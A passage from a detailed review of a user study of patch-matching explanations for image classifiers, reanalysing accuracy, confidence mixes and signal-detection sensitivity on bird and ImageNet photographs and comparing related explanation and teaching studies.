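| EMD-Corr | 74.1 | 47.5 | 24.6 | 8 |
| CHM-Corr | 76.7 | 50.9 | 16.2 | 6 |

At similar confidence scores, people with no explanation rejected about the same share of wrong labels as people who saw marked patches. Their published overall rate was 12 points lower than that of CHM-Corr users, mainly because more of the wrong labels they saw had high confidence scores. If they had kept their rejection rate at each confidence level but had seen CHM-Corr's mix of scores, they would have rejected about 52% of the wrong labels, compared with 53% for CHM-Corr users.

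Adjusting for differences in score among the right labels favours CHM-Corr. For scores between 35% and 75%, CHM-Corr users accepted 78% of the right labels and users with no explanation accepted 64%, though the second figure rests on only 83 judgements. If the no-explanation group had seen CHM-Corr's mix of scores, it would have accepted about 82% of the right labels instead of 90%, and its overall accuracy would have been about 67%, compared with CHM-Corr's 69.7%. That leaves CHM-Corr users two or three points ahead, but most of the lead comes from accepting right labels.

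This adjustment is rough. A score of 50% from ResNet-50 does not mean the same as ten votes out of 20, so photographs with the same score may differ in difficulty. The three bands are also wide. The reweighting cannot prove that the marked patches failed to help people catch errors, but it makes it plausible that the patches contributed almost nothing to the gap.

The comparison with kNN is much more reliable. Both classifiers count votes among 20 training images and rarely gave wrong labels with high confidence. CHM-Corr users rejected more wrong labels than kNN users in all three confidence bands. If kNN users had seen CHM-Corr's mix of confidence scores, they would have rejected about 34% of the wrong labels, only slightly more than the 33% they did reject.

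### What happened on everyday objects

On ImageNet, users with no explanation had the highest accuracy and rejected the most wrong labels. Their accuracy was 2.7 points higher than that of EMD-Corr users and 4.3 points higher than that of CHM-Corr users. T-tests on the published figures give p-values of about 0.02 and 0.0005. Differences in the confidence scores shown to users do not explain this result. ResNet-50 and CHM-Corr showed a score of 75% or more on nearly the same share of wrong labels, 17% and 18%, and users with no explanation rejected more wrong labels in every confidence band.

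One likely reason is that people already know what most ImageNet objects look like. Someone who recognises a washing machine can reject the label "stove" without seeing any examples, and seeing five stoves that resemble it can only make the wrong label seem more reasonable. By contrast, most lay users can't check a bird label against their own knowledge. The ImageNet photographs that misled the most users fit this account, since the largest group of them were of carnivores, mainly dogs of particular breeds.

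Nguyen and colleagues concluded that explanations hurt users on ImageNet, but they pointed out that the groups judged different photographs and labels. ResNet-50 labelled a police van "bobsled" and a stretcher "chain saw", and all four people who saw each label rejected it. If a classifier makes many absurd mistakes like these, its users will score well with or without an explanation.

The 2021 study had avoided this problem by giving all its groups labels from the same classifier. In that study, users who saw nearest images did somewhat better on ImageNet than users who saw no explanation, but the paper reports no significant difference. Together, the two studies do not establish whether similar images help or harm people on familiar objects.

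Some ImageNet labels that were scored as wrong were also defensible. ImageNet-ReaL lists "library" and "bookcase" as the correct labels for one photograph that kNN labelled "bookshop", and all three users who saw it accepted kNN's label. Two EMD-Corr users accepted "seashore" for a photograph whose listed label is "sandbar". The study counted these answers as failures to catch an error, though many careful people would answer the same way.

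### More useful than nearest neighbours

The paper's abstract calls the patch-matching explanations "more useful to users than kNN explanations". The evidence for this is good on CUB, where users were significantly more accurate with either kind of patch-matching explanation than with kNN. On ImageNet, the evidence is good only for EMD-Corr, whose users were 3.1 points more accurate than kNN users. CHM-Corr users were 1.5 points more accurate, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

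However, kNN is a weak baseline. On both datasets, its users rejected the fewest wrong labels, fewer than people who saw only the label and its score, with no explanation. On ImageNet, users of EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr rejected more wrong labels than kNN users, but still fewer than people who saw no explanation.

Nguyen and colleagues also claim in the abstract that their explanations help users reject wrong decisions more accurately than all the other methods they tested. The raw CUB figures support this claim, but the ImageNet figures contradict it. On ImageNet, users with no explanation rejected 70% of the wrong labels, compared with 63% for EMD-Corr users and 60% for CHM-Corr users.

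### A flycatcher, a tow truck and a warbler

The type of explanation may have affected how users judged one CUB photograph of a Sayornis, a bird of the phoebe group. Both kNN and CHM-Corr wrongly labelled it an olive-sided flycatcher, a related species. All four kNN users accepted the label, while all three CHM-Corr users rejected it.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the kNN exemplars looked much alike, while the CHM-Corr exemplars were more varied and gave users more evidence against the label. Second, some boxes marked uninformative background, and a user who sees the classifier matching background may well doubt its judgement. In that case, the explanation helped by exposing a poor comparison rather than by showing how two birds differ.

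Seven people are too few to show which account is right, or even whether the explanation mattered. If kNN users reject each wrong label with a probability of 33% and CHM-Corr users with a probability of 53%, a split as clean as this one would occur by chance on about 3% of the photographs. The researchers searched many photographs for such splits and printed eight, each with two to four users per group.

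Explanations can also lead people to accept a wrong label, as happened with an image of a tow truck that ResNet-50 and EMD-Corr both labelled "cab". All the users who saw only the label and its score rejected it, but two of the four who saw EMD-Corr's explanations accepted it, as did one of the two who saw EMD-Corr's images without marks. Tow trucks and cabs both have wheels, windows and headlights, so an explanation that matches parts can make the wrong label look well supported.

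This comparison also involves very few people. Nguyen and colleagues write that six people rejected the label without an explanation, but that total adds two panels of three users each, and both panels may show the same three. With three users on one side and six on the other, all three acceptances would fall on the side with six about a quarter of the time by chance.

Explanations can also lead people to reject a correct label. CHM-Corr correctly identified a magnolia warbler, a bird with dark stripes on its underside, but its five boxes missed the stripes. Both users who saw this explanation rejected the label. In the same set of examples, three users rejected a correctly labelled California gull. The boxes missed the tips of its wings, and the black tips of its legs were hidden in the photograph. The other three examples are poor photographs that show no distinctive features, so users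 might have rejected those labels under any explanation.

### Limits of the comparison

The main weakness of the study is that the groups differed in more than the explanation, because each classifier made different mistakes. On the CUB test photographs, ResNet-50 made about 820 mistakes and CHM-Corr about 970, and the researchers drew 300 from each set separately. Some of CHM-Corr's extra mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than ResNet-50's. A cleaner comparison would use the same photographs, labels and scores for every group and change only the explanation.

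The significance tests account for variation among users but not among photographs. A different draw of 300 wrong labels could move a group's rejection rate by two or three points, even with the same users. That is too little to explain the 20-point gap between CHM-Corr and kNN on birds, but it matters for the smaller gaps.

The qualifying round may also have affected the groups differently. People practised with the format they would later use, and pairs of coloured boxes probably take longer to understand than a row of photographs. Anyone confused by the boxes could fail the round and be left out of the results. The averages therefore include only people who had shown they could use the display.

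Crowdworkers are a reasonable stand-in for the general public, but they have little reason to study a difficult photograph for long. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a controlled laboratory setting could give better data. The study also had no expert group, and an ornithologist might use the marked patches differently from a lay person. Someone who knows that two species differ in their wing bars can check whether the patches include the wing.

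Half of the labels in the test were wrong, far more than in ordinary use, where CHM-Corr mislabels about one in six CUB photographs. A balanced test is a good way to measure whether people catch errors, but rejecting correct labels affects the score much less than it would at the ordinary error rate.

No one seems to have independently replicated or reanalyzed the study. The researchers share the training screens and test trials on their code page, *visual correspondence XAI*, and offer further materials to anyone who wants to repeat the experiment. The nearest follow-up is *Allowing Humans to Interactively Guide Machines Where to Look* (2024), in which 18 users made 1,400 decisions about bird photographs. It compared CHM-Corr's fixed explanations with a version that users could edit and found no significant difference in accuracy. Both conditions used CHM-Corr explanations, so the result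 doesn't show whether they are better than kNN's or than no explanation.

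## Did the gain come from the marked patches or from the examples?

On bird photographs, most of the gain over kNN came from showing the marked patches. Nguyen and colleagues showed one group CHM-Corr's labels and exemplars with the coloured boxes, and another group the same kind of display without the boxes. The group with boxes scored four points higher, and a test with EMD-Corr gave a similar result. On ImageNet, the boxes made no clear difference with either classifier.

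### The same kind of exemplars, with and without boxes

CHM-Corr and kNN differ in their labels and exemplars as well as in the boxes. But CHM-Corr and CHM-NN users judged labels from the same classifier, with the same kind of confidence score and exemplars chosen the same way. The same holds for EMD-Corr and EMD-NN. These two comparisons also avoid the large differences in confidence scores that make the no-explanation group hard to compare with the others.

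The table gives the average percentage of correct answers. The intervals are approximations calculated from the paper's averages, standard deviations and group sizes; the paper does not report them.

| Photographs and classifier | Boxes shown | Boxes hidden | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, CHM-Corr | 69.72 | 65.72 | +4.00 | 0.9 to 7.1 |
| CUB, EMD-Corr | 67.64 | 64.12 | +3.52 | 0.9 to 6.2 |
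| ImageNet, CHM-Corr | 77.23 | 77.56 | −0.33 | −2.9 to 2.3 |
| ImageNet, EMD-Corr | 78.87 | 77.72 | +1.15 | −1.6 to 3.9 |

Each user judged 30 photographs, so a gain of four percentage points means about one more correct answer per user. Nguyen and colleagues found that both differences were statistically significant on CUB, but neither was on ImageNet.

Combining the two classifiers gives a more precise estimate. The boxes added about 3.7 points on CUB (interval 1.7 to 5.7) and about 0.4 points on ImageNet (interval −1.5 to 2.3). If the boxes helped equally on both datasets, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The boxes therefore probably helped more with birds than with everyday objects, which most people can recognise unaided.

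The comparison would be cleanest if both groups had judged the same photographs, but the paper leaves this unclear. Nguyen and colleagues write that they drew 300 right and 300 wrong labels for every classifier, and that the unmarked displays were exactly the same explanations without the boxes. This suggests that CHM-Corr and CHM-NN users shared one set of 600 photographs. But the paper's total of 7,200 test images counts 600 for each of the six groups on each dataset, which would also fit six separate draws. At least one photograph, the tow truck labelled "cab", went to both EMD-Corr and EMD-NN users, but separate draws would also produce some overlap. Comparing the test trials that the researchers share through *visual correspondence XAI* would settle the question.

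If the draws were separate, CHM-Corr and CHM-NN users would have shared only about 90 of their 300 wrong CUB labels, and one group could have received easier photographs by chance. The intervals in the table do not account for this. Doing so would widen them, perhaps enough for each CUB interval to reach zero. The combined estimate is safer, because chance could explain it only if the marked group had received easier photographs with both classifiers.

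The marked and unmarked screens may have differed in layout as well as in the boxes. In the marked display on the researchers' code page, a row for the query image sits directly above the row of exemplars, so a reader can compare each pair of boxes across the two rows. If the unmarked screens left out this extra row, part of the gain for users of CHM-Corr and EMD-Corr could come from the more convenient layout.

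The study also can't show whether the position of the boxes mattered. CHM-NN users saw no boxes, so the four-point gain could come from matching the right patches or from having any boxes on the screen. Even randomly placed coloured boxes might make people look longer at each picture or be more suspicious of the label. A group that saw the same exemplars with boxes on random patches would have separated these explanations. The test was also balanced, so people could gain points by catching more errors even if they also rejected more correct labels.

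### What the unmarked exemplars added

CHM-Corr users scored 4.97 points higher than kNN users on CUB. Part of that lead could come from the change of classifier and exemplars, and part from the boxes. CHM-NN users saw CHM-Corr's exemplars without the boxes, so their scores can be used to roughly separate the two parts. The table does this for all four leads over kNN.

| Change in what users saw | CUB, CHM-Corr | CUB, EMD-Corr | ImageNet, CHM-Corr | ImageNet, EMD-Corr |
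|---|---|---|---|---|
| From kNN to re-ranked exemplars without boxes | +0.97 | −0.63 | +1.80 | +1.96 |
| Adding the boxes | +4.00 | +3.52 | −0.33 | +1.15 |
| Total lead over kNN | +4.97 | +2.89 | +1.47 | +3.11 |

On CUB, adding the boxes accounts for four fifths of CHM-Corr's lead over kNN and all of EMD-Corr's. On ImageNet, most of the lead was there without the boxes. The best ImageNet evidence that patch-matching explanations are more useful than kNN's is EMD-Corr's lead of 3.1 points, and only about a third of that lead came with the boxes.

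The figures for re-ranked exemplars without boxes each have a margin of error of roughly three points either way, so none differs significantly from zero. They also combine the effect of different pictures with the effect of different labels, because kNN makes its own mistakes.

Unmarked exemplars did not help people on CUB compared with no explanation, either. Users with no explanation scored 65.50%, and the three groups with unmarked exemplars scored between 64.12% and 65.72%. The best of these, CHM-NN, scored 0.2 points higher than the group with no explanation, with an interval from about −2.6 to 3.0.

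The comparison only tests whether up to five more photographs help someone who has already seen six photographs of the predicted species, so it doesn't show that pictures are useless for judging bird labels. To measure how much examples help overall, the researchers would have needed a group that saw only the species name.

The example photographs may even have lowered people's scores. With CHM-Corr's mix of confidence scores, the no-explanation group would have scored about 67%, a little more than CHM-NN's 65.7%. If the examples did lower scores, the boxes partly made up for that loss, and the full explanation helped people less than the four-point gain suggests. The adjustment is too rough to establish this, but nearest images did lower people's scores in the 2021 experiment with dog breeds.

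On ImageNet, the groups with unmarked exemplars scored 3.8 to 5.8 points below the no-explanation group, and adding boxes did not close the gap. The groups judged different photographs and labels, so some of this gap may be due to differences in test difficulty.

### Whether more varied exemplars helped

Nguyen and colleagues suggested that one reason CHM-Corr users rejected the wrong label for the Sayornis was the greater variety of the re-ranked examples. That variety does not depend on the boxes. Re-ranking by patches can bring in images with different poses or backgrounds, and a user who sees the predicted species from several angles may notice that the bird in the query image has the wrong bill or markings.

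To support this idea, Nguyen and colleagues used two standard measures of how much the exemplars in each explanation differed from one another. LPIPS compares images using a neural network's features, and MS-SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure at several scales. By both measures, the patch-matching classifiers' exemplars were more varied than kNN's.

However, these measurements cover only photographs chosen because kNN users judged them wrongly and CHM-Corr users judged them correctly. They can't show how varied the exemplars are for ordinary photographs. They also can't show that variety caused the better judgements, because they leave out the photographs on which varied exemplars failed to help or made people reject a correct label. A fair test would measure variety for all 600 photographs in each group and check whether people did better when the exemplars varied more.

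The groups with hidden boxes provide a better test. CHM-NN users saw the re-ranked exemplars, with any extra variety that re-ranking adds. Compared with kNN users on CUB, they scored only 1.0 point higher, and EMD-NN users scored 0.6 points lower. If variety were the main reason for CHM-Corr's success, CHM-NN users should have shown most of the same gain. Given the margins of error, variety could still have a small benefit of up to three or four points.

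Variety could still matter when boxes are shown. Boxes on varied photographs let the user check a part from several angles, while five similar photographs with boxes on the same parts may add little to one. No group saw kNN's exemplars with boxes, so the study measured the benefit of boxes only on re-ranked exemplars. Adding that group would show whether boxes help as much when the photographs are nearly alike.

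The choice of examples can affect people's judgement in other settings, as Ford and Keane found with Kannada digits. They chose images by how well they represented the class, while CHM-Corr chooses them by how well they match the query image. The two results are compatible because more varied examples are not necessarily more typical.

### Boxes and ratings of correctness

Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, also compared examples with and without boxes. They asked people to rate how correct a label was rather than to accept or reject it.

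Their method adds boxes to an existing classifier's decision after the fact. It starts with class activation mapping, a heatmap technique that estimates how much each region of an image counts towards the label. The method takes the region of the query image with the highest value and searches the 50 nearest training images for the region that resembles it most. If ω is the embedding of the query region and C(n, i, j) is the embedding of the region in row i and column j of training image n, the method finds the smallest distance

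‖ω − C(n, i, j)‖

Matching is limited to regions whose heatmap value is more than a fifth of the highest value in their own image. Otherwise, the match could be a patch of background that had little to do with the training image's class.

These boxes are less closely tied to the label than CHM-Corr's, because the classifier does not use the match to choose the label. Kenny and colleagues tested whether the regions that such heatmaps pick out mattered to the classifier by covering them up. On ImageNet, covering a small region had little effect, whichever method had selected it. They attribute this to the photographs often containing several objects that contribute to the label. A single box can therefore show a region that supports the label without showing everything the classifier relied on.

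For the user study, Kenny and colleagues recruited 163 native English speakers through Prolific. Each person saw 32 ImageNet photographs. The classifier had mislabelled 24 of them and correctly labelled the other eight, which served as attention checks. The researchers chose the mistakes at random from varied classes that people could easily understand, such as snails and lemons.

Each explanation consisted of one similar training image. Each participant saw half of the 24 mistakes with boxes marking a region in the query image and the matching region in the training image, and the other half without boxes. The researchers split the mistakes into two sets of 12, A and B. One group of 82 people saw boxes only on set B, and the other group of 81 saw them only on set A, so every mistake appeared both with and without boxes. Participants rated the statement "The program's labelling of the image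 is correct" from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

Kenny and colleagues first report that, when boxes were shown, mistakes received an average rating of 1.93 in set B and 1.77 in set A. They take this statistically significant difference as evidence that highlighting affects how correct a mistake seems. But people saw boxes in both cases, so the comparison is between different photographs. They mention in a footnote that set B received higher ratings in general, which could explain the difference even if the boxes had no effect.

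More relevant evidence comes from an analysis they added after seeing the results. Seven of the 24 mistakes had average ratings above 2, suggesting that people found the labels at least partly defensible. In one, the classifier had labelled a pot pie decorated with lemons as "lemon". For the four ambiguous mistakes in set B, the average rating was 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without.

This evidence is weak. It rests on four photographs from one of the two sets, and the researchers used people's ratings to decide which photographs were ambiguous. The reported p-value of 0.036 also comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.07. Kenny and colleagues report no overall difference between ratings with and without boxes across the 24 mistakes.

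Even if the effect is real, the boxes may not have misled anyone. In the pot-pie example, they mark lemon pulp in both pictures. A person puzzled by the label "lemon" can now see that the photograph contains lemons, and may reasonably find the label less wrong. Kenny and colleagues therefore describe the higher ratings as appropriate calibration, meaning that people's sense of correctness better fits an ambiguous picture. They also acknowledge that highlighting could make wrong labels look acceptable.

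An explanation that raises a label's rating could lower accuracy in an accept-or-reject task. If the official answer is "pot pie", everyone who switches from No to Yes because of the lemon makes an error. If the answer key allows both labels, as ImageNet-ReaL often does for photographs with several objects, the same switch is correct. The ratings measure how convincing a label seemed, not whether people became better at separating right labels from wrong ones. With only eight correct labels, all used as attention checks, the study was not designed to measure that.

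The result is consistent with the 2022 study, which found no clear benefit from boxes on ImageNet. When people can already see that a label is wrong, a box on a matching region may do little more than explain how the classifier made the mistake. The 2022 study found its gain on unfamiliar species, which Kenny and colleagues did not test.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the CUB comparison while keeping the examples fixed and changing only the boxes. Ford and Keane changed the examples without adding marks. Wickstrøm and colleagues compared whole explanation methods, which differed in more than their marks. We therefore don't know whether more accurate matches from newer networks would make boxes more useful to people.

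### Teaching people the difference between two birds

Experiments on teaching provide stronger evidence that adding marks to example images can help, but they use a different kind of mark. The boxes in these experiments show where images of two species differ, whereas CHM-Corr's boxes show where the query image resembles images of the predicted species.

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, developed the method that later experiments build on. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for a classifier to give another answer. Their method takes a query image that a neural network assigns to one class and a distractor image that it assigns to another. It then looks for the fewest regions that would change the query image's label if they were copied in from the distractor. In one example, the query image shows a crested auklet, a small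 seabird, and the distractor a red-faced cormorant. The method marks the beak in both photographs. A heatmap of the auklet might also mark its slender neck, which the cormorant shares.

The method swaps embeddings instead of pixels. If f(I) contains the patch embeddings of the query image and f(I′) those of the distractor, the edited image has the embeddings

f(I*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

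Here, P rearranges the distractor's patches so that any of them can take any position in the query image. The list a has a 1 for each patch to replace and a 0 for each patch to keep, and ∘ is patch-by-patch multiplication.

Trying every combination of swaps would take too long, so the method makes one swap at a time. On a 7 by 7 grid, there are 2,401 ways to replace one query patch with one distractor patch. The method tries them all, keeps the swap that most increases the probability of the distractor's class, and repeats the search until the label changes. It then marks the swapped patches for the user. EMD-Corr also considers 2,401 pairs, but it looks for pairs of similar patches. A black mask shared by both images could be an excellent match in EMD-Corr, but it would be useless here because swapping one mask for the other would not change the label.

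Goyal and colleagues used these marks to teach people to tell bird species apart. Learners studied photographs of the birds and then classified new, unmarked photographs. Those who had seen the paired regions marked classified 78.77% correctly, compared with 74.29% for those who had seen GradCAM heatmaps and 71.09% for those who had seen only the training examples. The statistical evidence for these differences was weak.

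*SCOUT* (2020) reports a similar experiment with much larger differences. Its highlighted photographs lit up the regions that distinguished the two species and darkened the rest. All learners chose "Don't know" in a test before the lesson, then studied ten pairs of bird photographs and took a test without highlights.

| What learners saw during the lesson | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Regions that distinguish the species | 95% |
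| Whole photographs | 77% |
| Randomly chosen regions | 60% |

Learners who saw whole photographs had the examples without marks, much like CHM-NN users. Marking the distinguishing regions raised accuracy by 18 points over that group, so in this task people learned something from the marks that they did not learn from the photographs alone.

The learners who saw random regions, without knowing they were random, did worse than those who saw whole photographs, so highlights do not help merely by being there. Part of the harm probably came from darkening the rest of the photograph, which can hide the one useful feature. Boxes like CHM-Corr's leave the whole picture visible, so a badly placed box should do less harm than a badly placed highlight.

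The choice of which regions to pair also matters. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Making Heads or Tails* that the method of Goyal and colleagues can replace a wing in one photograph with a head from another. Such a swap may change the network's label, but it doesn't show a learner how the wings or heads of the two species differ.

Their solution is to give each swap a score that also depends on whether the two patches show the same part. The method picks the swap with the highest value of

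log(probability of the other class) + 0.4 × log(probability that the patches match)

The matching probability comes from a separate network trained on unlabelled images. Vandenhende and colleagues found the classifier's own embeddings unsuitable for matching parts, because a network trained to separate classes often gives the same part different embeddings in different species. EMD-Corr may have the same weakness, since it pairs patches by embeddings from a network trained on labelled images.

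The new method also searches several photographs of the other species instead of one, in case a pose hides the relevant part. To save time, it tests how swapping patches affects the label only for the 10% of patch pairs that match best. In a lesson on bird species with 25 raters, people performed better with these explanations than with those of Goyal and colleagues or *SCOUT*. All of these explanations had marks, so the study compared the quality of the marks, not whether marked examples work better than plain ones.

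Marks can help more easily in a lesson about two species than in the accept-or-reject task, because the learner knows both candidates and the marks show the features that separate them. Someone judging one of CHM-Corr's labels sees examples of the predicted species only, which is why the boxes helped users so little in telling the two shrikes apart.

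## Did the marked patches sharpen judgement or only make people reject more?

On bird photographs, the marked patches made people reject more labels, both right and wrong. The published rates don't clearly show that people also got better at telling the two apart. Users in the 2022 study accepted too many labels to begin with, so rejecting more could by itself have raised their scores in a test with equal numbers of right and wrong labels. It would have lowered their scores if the classifiers had made errors at their ordinary rates.

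### How often people said No

In an appendix, Nguyen and colleagues report how often each group rejected a label, regardless of whether No was the correct answer.

| Photographs and classifier | Boxes hidden | Boxes shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, CHM-Corr | 23.06% | 33.73% | +10.67 |
| CUB, EMD-Corr | 21.24% | 32.70% | +11.46 |
| ImageNet, CHM-Corr | 31.06% | 32.49% | +1.43 |
| ImageNet, EMD-Corr | 32.51% | 35.08% | +2.57 |

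Half of the CUB labels were wrong, yet people who saw no boxes rejected less than a quarter of them. On ImageNet, the boxes hardly changed people's accuracy or how often they said No.

A group's acceptance rate A and its accuracy C are enough to work out how it treated right and wrong labels. Let H be the share of right labels that the group accepts and F the share of wrong labels that it accepts. In a balanced test,

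A = (H + F) / 2

C = (H + 1 − F) / 2

Adding the two equations, and subtracting one from the other, gives

H = A + C − 0.5

F = A − C + 0.5

CHM-NN users, who saw no boxes, had an acceptance rate of 0.7694 and an accuracy of 0.6572. They therefore accepted 92.7% of the right labels and 61.2% of the wrong ones. CHM-Corr users, who saw the boxes, accepted 86.0% of the right labels and 46.6% of the wrong ones. They rejected about 15 percentage points more of the wrong labels than CHM-NN users did, and about 7 points more of the right ones.

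About 69% of the extra rejections fell on wrong labels, so they were not random. If CHM-NN users had switched answers from Yes to No at random until they rejected as often as CHM-Corr users, their accuracy would have fallen from 65.7% to 63.5%, because most of the labels they accepted were right. But people could reject mostly wrong labels without learning anything from the boxes, by turning down the labels they were least sure about.

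### Sensitivity and criterion

Accuracy alone mixes how well people can tell two kinds of case apart with how readily they say Yes. Signal detection theory measures the two separately. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) applied it to the similar question of whether labels marking images in social media posts as AI-generated help readers judge the posts' claims or just make people believe less of everything.

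The theory assumes that the user forms an impression of how well each label fits, which can be pictured as a number. Right labels tend to produce higher numbers than wrong ones, but the two ranges overlap. The user accepts a label if its number exceeds a personal threshold, called the criterion.

In the simplest version, the numbers for right and wrong labels form two bell curves of equal width. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. Someone with a d′ of zero cannot tell right labels from wrong ones. The criterion, c, is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the peaks. The user tends to accept labels when c is negative and to reject them when it is positive.

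In this theory, H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models' decisions about when to act, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 98% becomes about 2.

Suppose a user accepts 84% of right labels and 50% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1 and a c of −0.5. If the user moves the threshold up to the midpoint, the two rates fall to 69% and 31%. Accuracy in a balanced test rises from 67% to 69%, even though d′ is still 1 and the user is no better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

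### The same sensitivity with and without boxes

Nguyen and colleagues did not carry out this analysis. The values below are new calculations from the CUB figures they published.

| Group | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 89.8% | 58.8% | 1.05 | −0.75 |
| kNN | 96.3% | 66.8% | 1.35 | −1.11 |
| CHM-NN (boxes hidden) | 92.7% | 61.2% | 1.17 | −0.87 |
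| CHM-Corr (boxes shown) | 86.0% | 46.6% | 1.17 | −0.50 |
| EMD-NN (boxes hidden) | 92.9% | 64.6% | 1.09 | −0.92 |
| EMD-Corr (boxes shown) | 84.9% | 49.7% | 1.04 | −0.51 |

Sensitivity (d′) is 1.17 for both CHM-NN users (1.451 − 0.285) and CHM-Corr users (1.080 + 0.087). With EMD-Corr's exemplars, it was slightly lower when people saw the boxes. In both comparisons, the criterion moved about 0.4 towards neutral. Under the equal-variance model, then, people scored higher with boxes because they were more reluctant to accept labels, and they were no better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

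The kNN group had the highest sensitivity (d′) and accepted labels most readily. This suggests that kNN users missed so many errors because they said Yes too easily, not because they were worse at telling right labels from wrong ones. But they judged different photographs and labels from the other groups, so their d′ may be higher because the material was easier. Their d′ also depends heavily on small differences in how many right labels they accepted, because z changes quickly near 100%. Accepting one percentage point fewer would have lowered it by about 0.11.

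### How firm this result is

The groups with and without boxes both had a d′ of 1.17, but the data aren't precise enough to show that the boxes had no effect on d′. Even if every answer were independent of the others, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 0.2 either way. A change of 0.2 is worth about three points of accuracy, so the boxes could have somewhat sharpened or blunted people's judgement. The shift in the criterion is much too large to be due to chance.

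The result also depends on the assumption that doubt comes in degrees. The gap between the two acceptance rates rose with the boxes, from 31 to 39 points for CHM-Corr and from 28 to 35 for EMD-Corr. In a balanced test this gap always equals 2C − 1, so it only restates accuracy. But it would be a good measure of sensitivity if people either recognised whether a label was right or guessed blindly, because guessing No more often would then lower both rates equally and not change the gap. In that case, the boxes would have raised the share of labels that people could judge without guessing from 31% to 39% for CHM-Corr. Graded doubt seems more realistic for photographs of birds that look more or less alike, but Yes-or-No answers cannot rule out all-or-nothing recognition.

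Another assumption is that the two bell curves have the same width. Wrong labels on CUB range from clearly different birds to near-identical species, so the impressions they leave may vary more than those of right labels. If the curve for wrong labels were 25% wider, and CHM-NN users had become just strict enough to accept 46.6% of the wrong labels, they would have accepted about 84% of the right ones. CHM-Corr users accepted 86%, so in that case the boxes would have sharpened their judgement slightly.

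Pooling everyone's answers can also hide differences between users. If two users both have a sensitivity (d′) of 1.4, but one accepts almost everything (c = −1.5) and the other has a neutral criterion (c = 0), averaging their acceptance rates before calculating d′ gives only 1.1. The pooled calculation could therefore conceal a real improvement if the boxes made some users much stricter and left others unchanged.

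Each user's individual answers would resolve this last problem, but d′ could not simply be calculated separately for each person. Each user saw only 15 right labels, and roughly a third of CHM-NN users would be expected to accept all 15, which makes z infinite. A statistical model would have to estimate all the users together and allow for some photographs being harder than others. Finding the shape of the curves would take new data in which people also rate how sure they are of each answer.

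### Where the gain appeared

Nguyen and colleagues also list users' accuracy on labels with confidence scores below a series of cut-offs. On CUB labels scoring below 65%, CHM-Corr users were correct 60.5% of the time and CHM-NN users 52.1%. For EMD-Corr, users were correct 58.3% of the time with boxes and 49.4% without.

The paper does not list users' accuracy for scores above the cut-off, but it can be estimated from the overall averages and the classifiers' results on the whole test set. By this estimate, people were correct about 83% of the time with CHM-Corr's boxes and 86% without them. For EMD-Corr, the estimates are 78% with boxes and 81% without.

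General caution would produce this pattern. By the same estimates, at least three quarters of the labels below the cut-off were wrong, so answering No more often improved accuracy there. It helped little above the cut-off, where more than four fifths of the labels were right. People whose judgement had become sharper should have improved in both ranges. The small losses at higher scores could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a gain.

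### When most labels are right

Outside a balanced test, CHM-Corr labels 83.3% of CUB photographs correctly. If p is the share of right labels, users' accuracy is

p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

The table applies this to each group, using its own classifier's accuracy for p. Someone who accepts every label scores p.

| Group | Balanced test | At the classifier's real accuracy | Accepting every label |
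|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 65.5% | 82.9% | 85.8% |
| kNN | 64.8% | 87.1% | 85.5% |
| CHM-NN (boxes hidden) | 65.7% | 83.7% | 83.3% |
| CHM-Corr (boxes shown) | 69.7% | 80.6% | 83.3% |
| EMD-NN (boxes hidden) | 64.1% | 84.2% | 85.0% |
| EMD-Corr (boxes shown) | 67.6% | 79.7% | 85.0% |

The ranking nearly reverses. The two groups that saw boxes drop from the highest scores to the lowest, and kNN users, who accepted the most, score highest. Reweighting the 2021 dog experiment for ordinary error rates had a similar effect on the group that saw nearest images.

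For CHM-Corr, the boxes cost 6.7 points on right labels and gain 14.7 points on wrong ones. They break even when

p × 6.7 = (1 − p) × 14.7

so p is about 69%. The boxes raise overall accuracy only if the classifier is right less often than that. For EMD-Corr, the limit is about 65%.

### When a missed error costs more

Accuracy gives equal weight to accepting a wrong label and rejecting a right one, but in many uses one error is worse than the other. For example, a birdwatcher who rejects a correct label can still look the bird up, while a wrong label that enters a survey may go uncorrected.

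Out of 1,000 labels from CHM-Corr, about 833 would be right and 167 wrong. At the acceptance rates in the study, the two groups would make these mistakes:

| | Right labels rejected | Wrong labels accepted | All mistakes | Total cost if a missed error costs five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes hidden | 61 | 102 | 163 | 571 |
| Boxes shown | 117 | 78 | 195 | 507 |

The boxes prevent 24 missed errors but cause 56 needless rejections. They are worth having if a missed error is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a needless rejection. For EMD-Corr, it has to be about three times as bad.

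More generally, the best criterion depends on how common each kind of case is, on the person's sensitivity and on the costs of the two mistakes, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out for people working with automated systems. If a missed error costs k times as much as a needless rejection, the best criterion under the equal-variance model is

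c = ln(k × (1 − p) / p) / d′

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best criterion at CHM-Corr's real accuracy is about −1.38. CHM-NN users, at −0.87, were already stricter than that, and the boxes moved people further from it. If missing an error is five times as bad as the other mistake, the best criterion is very close to zero, and the boxes moved people towards it.

With a d′ of 1.17 and both kinds of error weighted equally, even the best criterion would give an accuracy of only 84.8%, about one and a half points more than accepting every label. For a larger improvement, people would have to get better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

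### Whether people adapt to the error rate

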